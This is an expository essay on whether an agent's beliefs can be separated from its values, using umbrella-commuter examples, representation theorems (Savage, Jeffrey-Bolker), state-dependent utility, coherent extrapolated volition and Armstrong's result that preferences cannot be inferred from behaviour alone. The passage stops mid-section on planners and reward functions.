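# Separating an agent's beliefs from its values

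## What it means to separate beliefs from values, and why anyone would want to

An agent's actions depend on what it believes and what it wants. Separating the two means studying the agent's behaviour, brain or code to work out how much of what it does comes from its beliefs and how much from its goals. Philosophers and economists have long worked on versions of this problem. AI researchers took it up because they want machines that serve people's goals without copying people's mistakes.

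A commuter who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella illustrates the difficulty. Carrying it is a nuisance, which counts as a loss of 1 whatever the weather. Getting wet is a loss of $L$, and the commuter thinks rain has probability $p$. Going without the umbrella therefore has an expected loss of $pL$, so the commuter carries it when $pL > 1$.

Suppose two commuters both carry an umbrella. The rain-hater thinks rain fairly unlikely ($p = 0.2$) but strongly dislikes getting wet ($L = 10$). The pessimist minds rain much less ($L = 4$) but expects it half the time ($p = 0.5$). For both of them $pL = 2$, so they carry by the same margin, and nobody watching them leave the house could tell which is which. Then a forecaster whom both trust tells them that the chance of rain is 0.2. The rain-hater learns nothing new and still carries (2 against 1). The pessimist's expected loss from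 going without drops to 0.8, so the pessimist leaves the umbrella at home.

A split is a pair of beliefs and values that together reproduce an agent's behaviour. Either split works equally well for predicting what either commuter will do tomorrow on the same information. The difference matters once someone advises them, corrects them or acts for them. Suppose a friend who knows that the chance of rain is 0.2 packs the commuters' bags. If the friend mistakes the rain-hater for a pessimist and leaves the umbrella out, the rain-hater faces an expected cost of 2 instead of 1. Mistaking the pessimist for a rain-hater and packing an umbrella raises the pessimist's expected cost by only 0.2. A friend who copies what each commuter already does will pack both umbrellas, including the pessimist's, which is there because of a forecast the friend knows is wrong.

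### The basic terms

A belief is what the agent takes to be true or likely. The usual model of an agent's beliefs is a probability distribution, which gives each way the world might be a number between 0 and 1. A value is what the agent wants for its own sake, and the usual model is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Expected utility theory puts the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which also uses an umbrella to explain the theory, defines the expected utility of an act $A$ as

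$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The theory recommends the act with the highest total. The commuter has three possible outcomes: dry with free hands (utility 0), dry with an umbrella to carry ($-1$) and wet ($-L$). Carrying has expected utility $-1$ and going without has $-pL$, which gives the rule above.

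The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's version, the chance of rain is 0.6 and the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Changing the utilities to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. In the commuter's units, where carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 1, this change moves $L$ from 2 to 1.5, and at a 0.6 chance of rain taking the umbrella is better only when $L$ is above about 1.67. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a choice.

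In AI, an agent's policy is what it would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. The rain-hater and the pessimist act alike on an ordinary morning but have different policies, since they would respond differently to the forecast. An agent's reward function gives a number to each action in each state. It represents the agent's values in problems that run over many steps, where the agent tries to maximize its total reward. The commuter's reward is $-1$ for carrying an umbrella in any weather, $-L$ for going without one in the rain and 0 for going without one on a dry day.

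Treating values as numbers of this kind is a disputed modelling choice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what the values mean. They add that some values may have no common scale. The umbrella example avoids this problem because there are only two things to weigh, nuisance and wetness.

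Beliefs and desires can also be distinguished without numbers, by their opposite "directions of fit", an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) traces to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief resembles a statement, which is true if it matches the world, while a desire resembles a command, which is satisfied when the world changes to match it. The pessimist's expectation of rain was wrong if the day stays dry, but the wish to stay dry was only frustrated, not wrong, if it pours. Philosophers still disagree about what the comparison means literally.

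### Final values and means

Both commuters would say they want their umbrellas. They want them only as a means to staying dry, and a want of that kind already includes a belief that the umbrella will help.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula for the mixture. The total value of something is its value for its own sake, plus the difference that the agent expects it to make to other things the agent values:

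$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value of $o$ for its own sake, and each impact term compares how well the agent expects things to go with respect to $x_i$, with and without $o$. For the umbrella, $r$ is $-1$, the nuisance of carrying it. The impact on getting wet is $pL$, since the umbrella removes a chance $p$ of losing $L$. The total value of carrying it is therefore $pL - 1$, which is 1 for both the rain-hater and the pessimist. After the forecast, it is still 1 for the rain-hater but falls to $-0.2$ for the pessimist, even though the pessimist's final values have not changed.

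Confusing the two kinds of value causes practical errors. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she does not want the flu. A program that infers a reward function from her behaviour might wrongly conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then fail to infer that she would welcome other ways of avoiding the flu.

It can be hard to tell whether someone wants a thing as a means or as an end. Suppose that 3 of the rain-hater's 10 comes from the discomfort of wet clothes, and 7 from a belief that wet clothes will bring on a cold. If that belief is false and someone corrects it, $L$ falls to 3, $pL$ falls to 0.6, and the rain-hater leaves the umbrella at home too. Most of what looked like a strong value was a belief about illness. People can also want something both as a means and as an end. For example, a parent can want a child to do well for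 the child's sake, and also because worrying keeps the parent awake.

### Why the question arose for AI

Much of the interest among AI researchers goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what people should have a very powerful AI do. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that someone who knows this and hands over box A has not really helped, because Fred wanted the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

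Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control.

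Roughly, CEV corrects people's beliefs and keeps their values, as in the diamond example, but it can also weaken desires that people wish they did not have. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. So the procedure has to tell beliefs from values and then sort the values, and a mistake in the first step can affect the result. An AI that mistook the pessimist's umbrella habit for a value would keep protecting it, even though a weather report would have ended the habit.

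In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed CEV as the starting goal for the first superintelligence. Arbital's later account advises against this, calling CEV far too hard for any project's first attempt and noting that even phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. Two recent papers contrast their own proposals with CEV. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV still measures success by what humanity would want, so someone must solve the whole extrapolation problem before using it. The paper prefers minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any goal needs them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

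The problem survives on a smaller scale, though, with one assistant and one person. Researchers study it through assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows, and the robot has to learn it from what the human does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write the classical formula for how much the human favours an act $x$ as

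$$\nu(x) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(x(s))$$

with $p$ for the human's beliefs about the state of the world $s$ and $u$ for the human's "taste" in outcomes. In their own method the robot learns $\nu$ directly, and they do not force it to come apart into $p$ and $u$. That is a reasonable choice for predicting someone. But on the umbrella question the gap in $\nu$ between carrying and going without is 1 for both commuters, and a robot that has learned only this number will pack both umbrellas, even if it has seen a better forecast.

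Developers of current AI systems face the same issue. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and ask for care about people's "deep interests and intentions". They also apply the distinction to the model itself, attributing most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. These faults need different repairs, because better information would fix a model that did harm out of ignorance but would not change the values of a model that intended harm.

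### Why should preferences divide this way at all?

Separating beliefs from values assumes that they are two different things. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned that assumption in a 2009 forum post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* People treat beliefs as more objective than values and more open to correction. CEV relies on this difference when it replaces "wrong" beliefs but treats values with much more respect, so if the distinction is arbitrary, the choice of what to correct is arbitrary too.

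Dai split the puzzle into two parts. One is why human preferences should have even roughly the structure that expected utility theory needs, and in particular why they should satisfy Independence. Under Independence, what you prefer to happen in one possible world does not depend on what you think happens in the others. For example, if a commuter would rather have an umbrella than a raincoat if it rains, that should hold whatever the plans are for a dry day. Yudkowsky had argued that people who violate Independence would let others drain them of money through a series of trades. Dai doubted this because that kind of exploitation seems to require circular preferences, and preferences can violate Independence without being circular.

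The other part is why anyone should describe such preferences with one probability function and one utility function, when other descriptions fit the same choices equally well. Dai raised the possibility that the division between probabilities and utilities is an accident of human evolution and not a feature of all rational minds, without claiming that this was likely, and offered tentative answers in the discussion below the post.

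Two commenters in the same discussion disagreed about a dog that stops barking after someone hurts it for barking. One held that the dog's values hadn't changed and that it had come to believe barking leads to pain. The other thought it more plausible that some connections leading to the bark had weakened, in which case nothing in the dog marks the change as one of belief or of value. The dog barks less under either explanation, and whether it matters which is right depends on why one wants to separate beliefs from values.

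### What would count as success

People who try to separate an agent's beliefs from its values may want to identify states that are really present in the agent, find the best interpretation of the agent as a whole, or make a split that is good enough for helping it.

Someone looking for real states thinks a correct split reports a fact about what is going on inside the pessimist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functionalist theories of this type, on which a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles, such as prompting action and directing attention. A split that fits the behaviour could then still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers have distinguished being representable by a probability function and a utility function from having them. If an agent can be described as maximising expected utility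 with coherent beliefs, it can also be described as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility. The real states might also not exist, for example if the dog has only connection strengths.

On the interpretationist view, which the philosopher Donald Davidson held, to have a desire is to behave in such a way that others can legitimately interpret you as having it, under general principles such as taking people to choose means that suit their ends. There is then no hidden item that a search might fail to find. But the view depends heavily on its principles of interpretation, and whoever uses them has to explain why a description in terms of beliefs and utilities is better than its rivals. If two interpretations of the commuter are equally good, no further fact decides between them.

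Helping can require much less. Once a helper knows that the chance of rain is 0.2, they only need to find out whether $L$ is above 5. A helper who puts the rain-hater's $L$ at 8, when it is really 10, has the wrong split but still gives the right advice that day. The advice would be wrong only if the chance of rain were between 0.1 and 0.125, and even then the loss would be at most 0.25. Help is sometimes possible even when no utility function fits the person's preferences. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper can still let that person choose and make sure that the pizza is not poisonous.

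But whether a split is "good enough to help" depends on what helping is, and no split can answer that. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking does almost no harm, and asks whether an AI should go along with what the person wants or with what they would want if better informed. The AI can learn from a correct split that these differ, but not which to serve. Yudkowsky proposed that people helping a friend stop at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, so if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view stands. He thought that a superintelligence would need different precautions.

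## Why a rational agent's choices do not settle the question

The forecast distinguished the rain-hater from the pessimist only under the assumptions that an umbrella is exactly as annoying on a dry day as on a wet one and that both commuters adopt the forecaster's number as their own. Without those assumptions, other splits between beliefs and values also fit the rain-hater's choices. This would be true even if an observer knew every choice the rain-hater would ever make and none of them was a mistake.

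### What a representation theorem proves

People usually apply expected utility theory by starting with probabilities and utilities and calculating which act is best. A representation theorem starts instead with an agent's preferences. It shows that if they meet certain conditions, called axioms, some probability function and some utility function together rank the agent's options as the preferences do. The axioms mention only preferences. A typical one is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

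Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one that the agent does not care about for its own sake. Suppose the agent prefers $x$ to $y$, but does not mind whether they get $x$ if the proposition is true and $y$ if it is false, or the other way round. Ramsey concluded that the agent assigns the proposition a probability of 1/2. Gambles on it can then be used to measure utility, because an outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as an even chance of $x$ or $y$ must have a utility halfway between theirs. These utilities can in turn be used to work out other probabilities. If a commuter is indifferent between a sure gain of 2 units of utility and a gain of 10 that comes only if it rains, their probability of rain is 0.2.

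The statistician Leonard Savage gave a full set of axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, describe the two axioms that matter most here. One is the sure-thing principle, a version of the Independence condition that Wei Dai questioned. The other concerns bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if the train is late seems to think rain more likely, and Savage required this preference to hold whatever the prize. The agent's preferences among bets then rank all events by likelihood. Savage also assumed that the agent can divide events into ever smaller pieces, which makes the ranking fine enough to give each event exactly one probability.

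The theorem gives the agent exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. This appears to solve the problem for rational agents, because an observer could check that an agent's choices satisfy the axioms and then derive its beliefs and values from those choices.

### The same choices with different probabilities

Savage's utilities belong to consequences alone, so a given consequence is worth the same in every state. His probability function is unique only among descriptions that have this feature. Without it, an observer can pick any positive number $k(s)$ for each state, multiply the state's probability by $k(s)$ and divide all the utilities in that state by $k(s)$:

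$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) = \sum_s \big[k(s)\,P(s)\big]\,\frac{U(a,s)}{k(s)}$$

The only restriction is that the new probabilities must add up to 1. Every act $a$ keeps its expected utility, so no choice changes.

For the rain-hater, let $k$ be 2.5 in rain and 0.625 in dry weather. The costs and probabilities become:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original cost of carrying | 1 | 1 |
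| Original cost of going without | 10 | 0 |
| New probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New cost of carrying | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| New cost of going without | 4 | 0 |

Carrying still has an expected loss of 1 ($0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1.6$), and going without still has an expected loss of 2 ($0.5 \times 4$). The expected values of bets are also unchanged. For example, a prize worth 10 that arrives only if it rains had an expected value of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ in the old description. In the new description, the prize is worth only 4 in the rain, so its expected value is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$.

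The new commuter expects rain as often as the pessimist does and minds getting wet as much, but still carries the umbrella after hearing the forecast that made the pessimist leave it at home. If the original rain-hater would adopt a forecast of $q$, then under the new description the commuter who hears $q$ must come to expect rain with probability $4q/(1+3q)$. After a forecast of 0.2, the new commuter therefore expects rain with probability 0.5 and still carries the umbrella. Both the original rain-hater and the new commuter stop carrying it when the forecast falls below 0.1. At a forecast of 0.1, the new commuter's probability of rain is about 0.31, and carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home have the same expected loss, about 1.23.

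The new values are also ordinary. Many people find an umbrella more irritating on a dry day, when it is useless.

Financial traders make this kind of switch on purpose. Suppose a recession has probability 0.2, and an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times its average value in a recession and 0.875 times its average value otherwise. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays \$100 in a recession should sell for $0.2 \times 1.5 \times 100 = 30$ dollars. Traders can get the same price by treating a recession as if it had probability 0.3 and a dollar as if it were always worth the same. They call these adjusted figures risk-neutral probabilities, and they know the figures are not forecasts.

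### What Savage's axioms can detect

Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of variation in utility between states, but not the kind in the new description. They forbid preferences that reverse with the state. Karni and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt in freezing weather and the shirt to the coat in a heatwave.

A change in someone's attitude to risk also shows up in their choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a Mr. Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. If she lives, $x$ dollars will be worth $x$ to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and $x$ dollars will be worth only $\sqrt{x}$. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of \$100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, which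 gives him an expected utility of 10 rather than 5. With a prize of \$9, he prefers to bet on her death, which gives him 1.5 rather than 0.9. His ranking of the two bets depends on the prize, which violates Savage's axiom about bets.

Suppose instead that Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of living, and that every dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. A bet of \$100 on her survival is then worth 50 to him and the same bet on her death is worth 25, and the ratio is two to one whatever the prize. Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he gives her a 2/3 chance of living. His preferences violate none of Savage's axioms, because he ranks sums of money and gambles the same way in both states and only the scale differs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves that if a rational agent thinks every state possible, any other set of probabilities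 that leaves every state possible can be paired with state-dependent utilities that reproduce the agent's preferences exactly and still satisfy Savage's axioms.

Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition does not help. It gets probability 1/2 only if the prizes are worth the same whether it is true or false, and an agent's indifference between the two arrangements of prizes cannot show that. Baccelli gives an example that goes back to Mark Schervish and colleagues. Suppose that a crown will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it does not. A bettor is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it does not. If dollars have a constant value, the event has probability 1/2. But the same bettor must also be indifferent between winning two crowns if the event happens and winning one crown if it does not, so if crowns have a constant value,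 the event has probability 1/3. The bets do not show which currency, if either, has a constant value.

### Aumann's letter and the economists' attempts at a solution

Mr. Smith comes from the economist Robert Aumann's letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). He loves his wife, who faces a dangerous operation, and he must choose between a bet that pays \$100 if she survives and one that pays \$100 if a coin lands heads. As Karni and colleagues retell it, he may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would be worth so little to him without her. Aumann concluded that nothing in such a case qualifies as a consequence in Savage's sense, since nothing has a value independent of the state.

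Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but he kept his framework. He was willing to consider combinations that could never occur, such as the wife dying and yet being restored to her husband in good health. His theory needs such combinations because it includes acts that have the same consequence in every state. For the commuter, one such act results in getting soaked by rain whatever the weather. The philosopher James Joyce objects to these acts in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), arguing that a reasonable agent may think them impossible.

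Describing consequences in more detail creates a different problem. If "carrying an umbrella in the rain" and "carrying an umbrella on a dry day" are separate consequences, the new description of the rain-hater no longer gives one consequence two values. But then no consequence occurs in more than one state, so assuming that a consequence has the same value in every state rules nothing out.

Economists have mostly looked for more evidence. Karni and David Schmeidler proposed adding imaginary choices whose probabilities come from the person asking. Mr. Smith would compare, say, a 60% chance of being a widower with \$100 against a 50% chance of being married with nothing, with the other outcomes of each gamble and their probabilities also specified. Since the probabilities are given, his answers can reveal only his values, which then make it possible to infer his beliefs from his real bets.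 An early version, which Karni and Schmeidler published with Karl Vind in 1983, fixed the probabilities of the states in advance, and Karni and colleagues concede that the resulting beliefs depended on that arbitrary choice. Letting those probabilities vary freely gives a unique answer. In a 2015 paper, Baccelli accepts the method but stresses a limitation. Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a gamble that decides whether his wife lives, so the method has to rely on preferences that his actual choices can't reveal. Baccelli argues that any complete solution will have this feature.

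Another proposal, from the economist Jacques Drèze, uses agents who can influence which state comes about. Suppose one of the commuter's options raised the chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.4. With the values of $k$ above, the new probabilities for that option would be $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$ and $0.6 \times 0.625 = 0.375$, which add up to 1.375. Dividing them by 1.375 would make them probabilities again, but it would also shrink the expected utility of that option alone, so some choices would change. A forecast of 0.4 doesn't cause this problem, because it changes the probabilities for every option at once, and the division then scales every option's expected utility equally. Baccelli shows in the 2019 paper that if an agent's options involve as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, $k$ must be 1 in every state.

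None of a commuter's options changes the weather. Drèze's solution also assumes that, in a given state, an outcome's utility does not depend on which act produced it. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) treats that dependence as another way that descriptions of the same preferences can differ.

Baccelli's 2019 paper also finds that an agent's choices can sometimes reveal its beliefs even if it cannot influence the states. Some agents do not maximize expected utility but consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. Such an agent uses different probabilities for different acts, as Drèze's agent does, and under the same assumption its choices sometimes reveal its beliefs completely. But many people regard expected utility theory as the model of rationality, and if an agent that follows it cannot influence the states, its choices do not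 determine its probabilities.

### Preferences about the news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different framework in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Jeffrey's agents have preferences among all kinds of propositions, including both "it rains" and "I carry an umbrella". Roughly, an agent prefers one proposition to another if it would find the first better news.

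Preferences about news rule out the new description of the rain-hater. In the original description, a commuter who already has an umbrella does not care whether it rains, because carrying it lowers utility by 1 either way. In the new one, the commuter would be pleased to hear that it is raining, because carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 0.4 in rain and by 1.6 on a dry day. The two descriptions imply different preferences about the weather but the same choices, because nobody can choose the weather.

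A different freedom remains. Write $P(A)$ for the probability of an event and $U(A)$ for its expected utility if it happens, and let

$$Q(A) = P(A)\,U(A)$$

If two events cannot both happen, the $Q$ of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate $Q$s, just as with probabilities. Preferences depend only on the ratio $Q/P$, which is $U$. On a graph with $P$ along the horizontal axis and $Q$ up the vertical one, every event is an arrow from the origin, and the agent prefers the arrow with the steeper slope. Now mix the two quantities:

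$$P' = aP + bQ, \qquad Q' = cP + dQ$$

The new utility is $U' = (c + dU)/(a + bU)$. It rises whenever $U$ rises if $ad > bc$ and $a + bU$ is positive for every outcome. The second condition also keeps the new probabilities positive. When $b = 0$, only the unit and zero point of utility change. Any other value of $b$ also changes the probabilities but leaves the preferences the same.

Suppose a traveller must take the left or the right path and does not know which of two worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a splendid city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits ($-1$). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp ($-0.5$). The traveller thinks the worlds equally likely, has not yet decided and gives each combination of path and world a probability of 0.25. Rotating all the arrows anticlockwise by 30 degrees means setting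 $a = d = 0.866$, $b = -0.5$ and $c = 0.5$. After rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1, the result is:

| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
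| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The six events keep their order, and the traveller still goes left. But the difference between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. The traveller's beliefs have also changed. The original traveller thought that the choice of path had nothing to do with which world was real. Now each world still has probability 0.5, but taking the left path raises the probability of Right World to 0.75, and taking the right path raises the probability of Left World to 0.69.

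Preferences about news do settle some comparisons of likelihood, as Samet and Schmeidler (2019) explain in *Desirability relations in Savage’s model of decision making*. Their test uses two events that the agent finds equally desirable and a third that is better than both. If "the first or the third" is better news than "the second or the third", the second event must be more likely than the first, since it dilutes the good news more. The axioms require the test to give the same answer whichever third event one uses. But the test only works for equally desirable events, and mixing $P$ with $Q$ multiplies the probabilities of two such events by the same factor, $a + bU$, so their relative probabilities never change.

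Samet and Schmeidler describe all the pairs of probability and utility that fit such preferences. Their example is Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal that may accept it, reject it or ask for revisions. The possible descriptions of Eve form a line from the least to the most optimistic. As the probability of the better results goes up, the extra utility Eve gets from them goes down to compensate. The traveller's rotation went the other way, lowering the probability of the splendid city and raising its utility.

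### What would restore a single answer

In Samet and Schmeidler's model, a single pair results once Eve has preferences about the news under many different acts and those preferences are consistent with one another. One condition is that the test of likelihood gives the same results whichever act she has chosen. Savage's framework similarly requires that the probability of each world not depend on the traveller's path. In the example, no mixture with $b \neq 0$ satisfies that condition. The condition is reasonable for a traveller, because turning left is very unlikely to change which world is the actual one, but it builds part of the traveller's beliefs into the description before anyone examines the preferences.

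The assumption that utility does not depend on the state removes the freedom to choose $k$. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a "convention" because it has no consequences for choice. That seems right as long as choices are the only evidence. A commuter might in fact find umbrellas equally annoying in all weathers, and their preferences about news would be evidence of whether they do. But an observer who assumes this because it makes the mathematics work learns nothing about the commuter.

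Unbounded utility removes the freedom to mix $P$ and $Q$. The traveller's rotation multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to $0.866 - 0.5U$, which is negative when $U$ is above about 1.73. If the traveller could reach a city worth 2, a 30-degree rotation would give that city a negative probability, and only a smaller rotation would work. If there were no limit to how good or how bad outcomes could be, no rotation would work. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) contrasts the "classic uniqueness" that holds in some cases with the "weird" kind that holds in others.

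Whether an agent's utilities have limits is a fact about the agent, not a convention, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish it, because any finite set of choices fits a utility function with very distant limits. Assuming that utilities have no limits also conflicts with Savage's theory, because Peter Fishburn discovered that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, as Karni and colleagues report. Even with this assumption, an observer who sees only choices cannot determine $k$, since dividing a state's utilities by a constant works just as well when they have no limit.

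A third approach treats judgements of likelihood as evidence in their own right. Joyce's theorem starts with two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what it thinks more likely, each under various suppositions. If both rankings meet his axioms, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from their unit and zero point. If the rain-hater judges a dry day more likely than a wet one, that rules out a 0.5 probability of rain. Comparisons with other events, such as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five, would bring the figure down to 0.2. Joyce argues that trying to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational desire was a mistake in any case.

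If the agent really makes such judgements, this approach relies on a fact about the agent. The objection is that what people say may be poor evidence of what they believe. Savage and his followers preferred bets partly because a bet shows a belief that someone is prepared to act on, whereas a statement about likelihood may be careless or insincere. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepts that "unsubstantiated verbal reports" are the only way to find out someone's true probabilities. But bets can mislead too. Baccelli's 2015 paper describes a political expert who is sure a certain candidate will win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter afterwards. She will not bet on the candidate at all, so asking her for her forecast would work much better than offering her bets.

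### Does learning settle it?

Probabilities also have a use apart from choice. People revise their beliefs when they look at the clouds or read a forecast, and those beliefs turn out to be accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone acts on them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that a representation theorem gives no reason to think that the probabilities it constructs are the agent's degrees of belief. Many philosophers hold that the standards for belief come from the aim of truth, so Easwaran starts with probability and utility and derives from them what an agent should prefer. On this view, a commuter who gives rain a probability of 0.2 has a different belief from one who gives it 0.5, and if it rains on one morning in five, only the first is right.

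This is a good reason to think that beliefs are more than a device for summarizing preferences, but it is less useful for finding out what someone believes, because the probabilities in the alternative descriptions can also be updated on evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for such updating, gives $4q/(1+3q)$ for a commuter whose odds on rain start out four times as high. The traveller's new probabilities also obey the rule, and one can update $Q$ on new evidence in the same way as $P$.

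The new commuter's beliefs look odd, though. Suppose it rained on 200 of the thousand mornings when the forecaster announced a 0.2 chance of rain. The commuter knows this, hears 0.2 again and still gives rain a probability of 0.5. That is consistent, because someone can start out convinced that this morning is unlike the others, but few people would call it reasonable. An observer who requires beliefs to respond sensibly to evidence can reject this split between beliefs and values, along with many others. But that requirement goes beyond consistency, and the observer has to assume it rather than infer it from the choices. It would also lead the observer to misread a commuter who really did give rain a probability of 0.5 despite the forecaster's record, and who was more annoyed by an umbrella on dry days.

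## Why the problem is worse for an agent that makes mistakes

Real commuters sometimes ignore a forecaster with a good record. They also forget their umbrellas, misread the sky and keep up habits that are no longer useful. An observer who allows for such mistakes has many more possible explanations for what a commuter does. The alternative description of the rain-hater changed the probability of rain and the size of the losses, but getting wet was still a loss. If mistakes of any kind are possible, getting wet could even be a gain. Someone who carries an umbrella on every wet morning might love getting wet but consistently choose the action that keeps them dry.

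### An agent with two buttons

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the simplest illustration in his post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. His agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outside observer controls a third button, X. H's whole program is to start by pressing B(0) repeatedly, switch to its other button whenever the observer presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

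Armstrong offers three reward functions for H. If the reward is the number of times H presses B(0), then X works like coercive brain surgery, because it forces H to stop doing what H wants. If the reward is the number of times H presses B(1), then X releases H from something like an annoying social obligation. If the reward is for pressing whichever button H is currently pressing, then X changes what H enjoys, and H never makes a mistake. All three are consistent with everything H will ever do, and the observer cannot tell which is right even with H's full program.

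Some readers objected that H is too simple to want anything. One thought that even a thermostat has more going on inside it, and another asked about the values of a pen whose tip retracts at the press of a button. The objection seems fair for H, but Armstrong replied that accidents shift many human values, especially unexamined ones, in much the same way. He also gave a harder case, a chess program that holds on to its bishops. It may be aiming to keep them, or it may be aiming to win and have a programming fault that makes it overrate bishops. A chess program chooses moves by comparing their results, so it is harder to dismiss the question by denying that the program has aims.

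Another reader suggested looking at biology. If pressing X lowered a creature's evolutionary fitness, then X would be damaging it, and the first reading would be right. This test only helps someone who already accepts loss of fitness as the criterion for a mistake.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalize the example in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. The NeurIPS machine learning conference published the work later that year as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

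They describe a person in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. The person has a reward function $R$, with values between $-1$ and 1, and a policy $\pi$ that involves no randomness. Between the two stands a planner, which they write as $p$, the letter that stood for the chance of rain in the earlier examples. A planner takes any reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

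$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows all of $\pi$, so watching for longer cannot help.

A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward it receives. Other planners look only one step ahead, give in to temptation or choose partly at random. False beliefs are also part of the planner, so the pessimist's planner returns the policy that would be best if it rained half the time. The problem is therefore wider than separating beliefs from values, because the planner also includes everything else that can go wrong between wanting something and doing it. If a commuter leaves an umbrella at home one day, even an observer who knows that the commuter hates rain can't tell from this alone whether the commuter disbelieved the forecast or forgot the umbrella.

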